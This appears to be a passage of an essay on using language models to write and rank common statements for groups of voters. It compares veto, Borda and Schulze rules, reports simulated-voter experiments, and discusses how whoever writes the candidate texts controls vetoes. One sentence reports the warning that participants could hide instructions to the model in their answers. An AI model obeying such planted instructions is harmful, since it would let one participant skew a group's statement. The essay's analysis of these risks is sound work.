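No method can do substantially better. Suppose the source produces only two texts, and half of the voters prefer each. If one text has a probability slightly above 0.5 + ε, only that text is unblocked. Finding out which text is more common requires sampling, and like working out which way a slightly biased coin leans, it takes about 1/ε² draws.

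Drawing an unblocked text takes far fewer samples than identifying one. For ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, 30 draws are enough to include at least one unblocked text, but the formula for identifying one requires about 10,800. The first voter would then have to name the worst of 10,800 texts. No human could do this, so at that scale a model has to answer on the voters' behalf.

In practice, small samples seem to work. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds, write one statement for each on a political topic, and rank all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. They gave each voting rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They then scored each winner by the smallest tolerance at which no group among all 100 voters could block it, where zero is best.

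On abortion, every group's veto power would have to be reduced by an average of 0.0008 to protect the winner of the simultaneous veto procedure that selected draft B. The average was 0.0075 for Borda scores and 0.0108 for the Schulze method. Choosing the text with the most first places averaged 0.0865, which is worse than picking a text at random, at 0.0609. The veto procedure did best on every topic, but it was designed to do well on this measure. The Schulze method's result also looks less bad in absolute terms, because it amounts to only about one percentage point of veto power.

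A language model that wrote its own common-ground statement from descriptions of the voters also did well on abortion, with a figure of 0.0030. When all the voters were conservative, its figure rose to 0.1065, or 0.2775 when it was given only the topic, while the veto procedure stayed at 0.0013. The model's common-ground statements seem to fit the general population much better than a group with unusual views.

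### Whoever writes the candidates sets the yardstick

Chooi and colleagues give an example that shows both the strength and the weakness of measuring vetoes by a source of texts. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements for every one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. Under the Schulze method, which the developers of the Habermas Machine chose partly because copies of a text don't affect the result, the insult wins however many neutral versions there are. Under the proportional veto, any group with more than 1 per cent of the voters that prefers the other 99 per cent of the texts can block the insult.

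If the model instead wrote 99 insulting statements for every neutral one, only a group with more than 99 per cent of the voters could block the insults. Whoever chooses the model or writes the prompt therefore controls how many voters it takes to block a given kind of text. Chooi and colleagues say the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model that its developers have not tuned towards particular opinions, or texts written from the perspective of randomly chosen voters. The second option seems easier to defend, since each voter then has equal influence on the source. If people could add texts to the source, someone could gain veto power by submitting many versions of one text.

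The guarantee for the slates has a related weakness, because it covers every possible statement only in theory. In practice, it depends on how well the model can write statements that a group would like, and nobody can measure how much the model misses. Fish and colleagues also warn that someone could hide instructions to the model in their answer, since participants' own words go into the prompt.

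### Predicted approvals are not votes

*Habermolt* (2026), in which AI agents write and rank statements for the people they represent, sorts systems of this kind by who writes the candidates and who chooses among them. People do both on Polis, while a model does both in PROSE. In the Habermas Machine, a model writes the texts and narrows them down, and the members rank the ones that remain.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates even the participants in its deliberation experiment. Agents that stand in for lawmakers rate each candidate text from 1 to 5, and the text with the highest average becomes the common statement. Even if the agents predicted the lawmakers' ratings accurately, this rule would favour majorities. A text that 80 people rate 5 and 20 people rate 1 averages 4.2, and beats a text that all 100 rate 4.

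A prediction also differs from a vote because the person hasn't decided anything. They may change their mind when they read the text, and can't be held to an approval that a model predicted. Fish and colleagues see the lack of transparency as perhaps the biggest challenge. Their second survey is one remedy, because people who had no part in producing the slate could have rejected it. They also suggest replacing each generative query with a round in which people and models propose statements and the participants vote. This would restore approval ballots, but it would take participants far more time.

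### A representative slate is not a common text

BJR matches each person to one statement and doesn't take into account their opinion of the others. If 60 of 100 people want a rule and 40 want the opposite, a budget of 200 words gives 120 words to the first view and 80 to the second. The result reports the disagreement fairly, but nobody could follow it as a code of conduct. Each of the five statements in the chatbot pilot begins with "the most important rule", but the rule is not the same in all five. Four of them also overlap, which is appropriate in a summary of public opinion but would make a common text tedious to read.

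A single common-ground statement avoids contradictory parts but can end up with very little content. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Blair and Larson look for a compromise in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025). They treat each next word as a group decision, so that fairness shapes the text as a model writes it, not only the choice between finished versions.

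If the candidates are whole texts, the vote can also settle the length, because people who want a shorter text can rank the shorter ones higher. This works only if the candidates differ in length. In the experiment with simulated lawmakers, every candidate had to stay within 200 tokens, so nobody could vote for a longer one.
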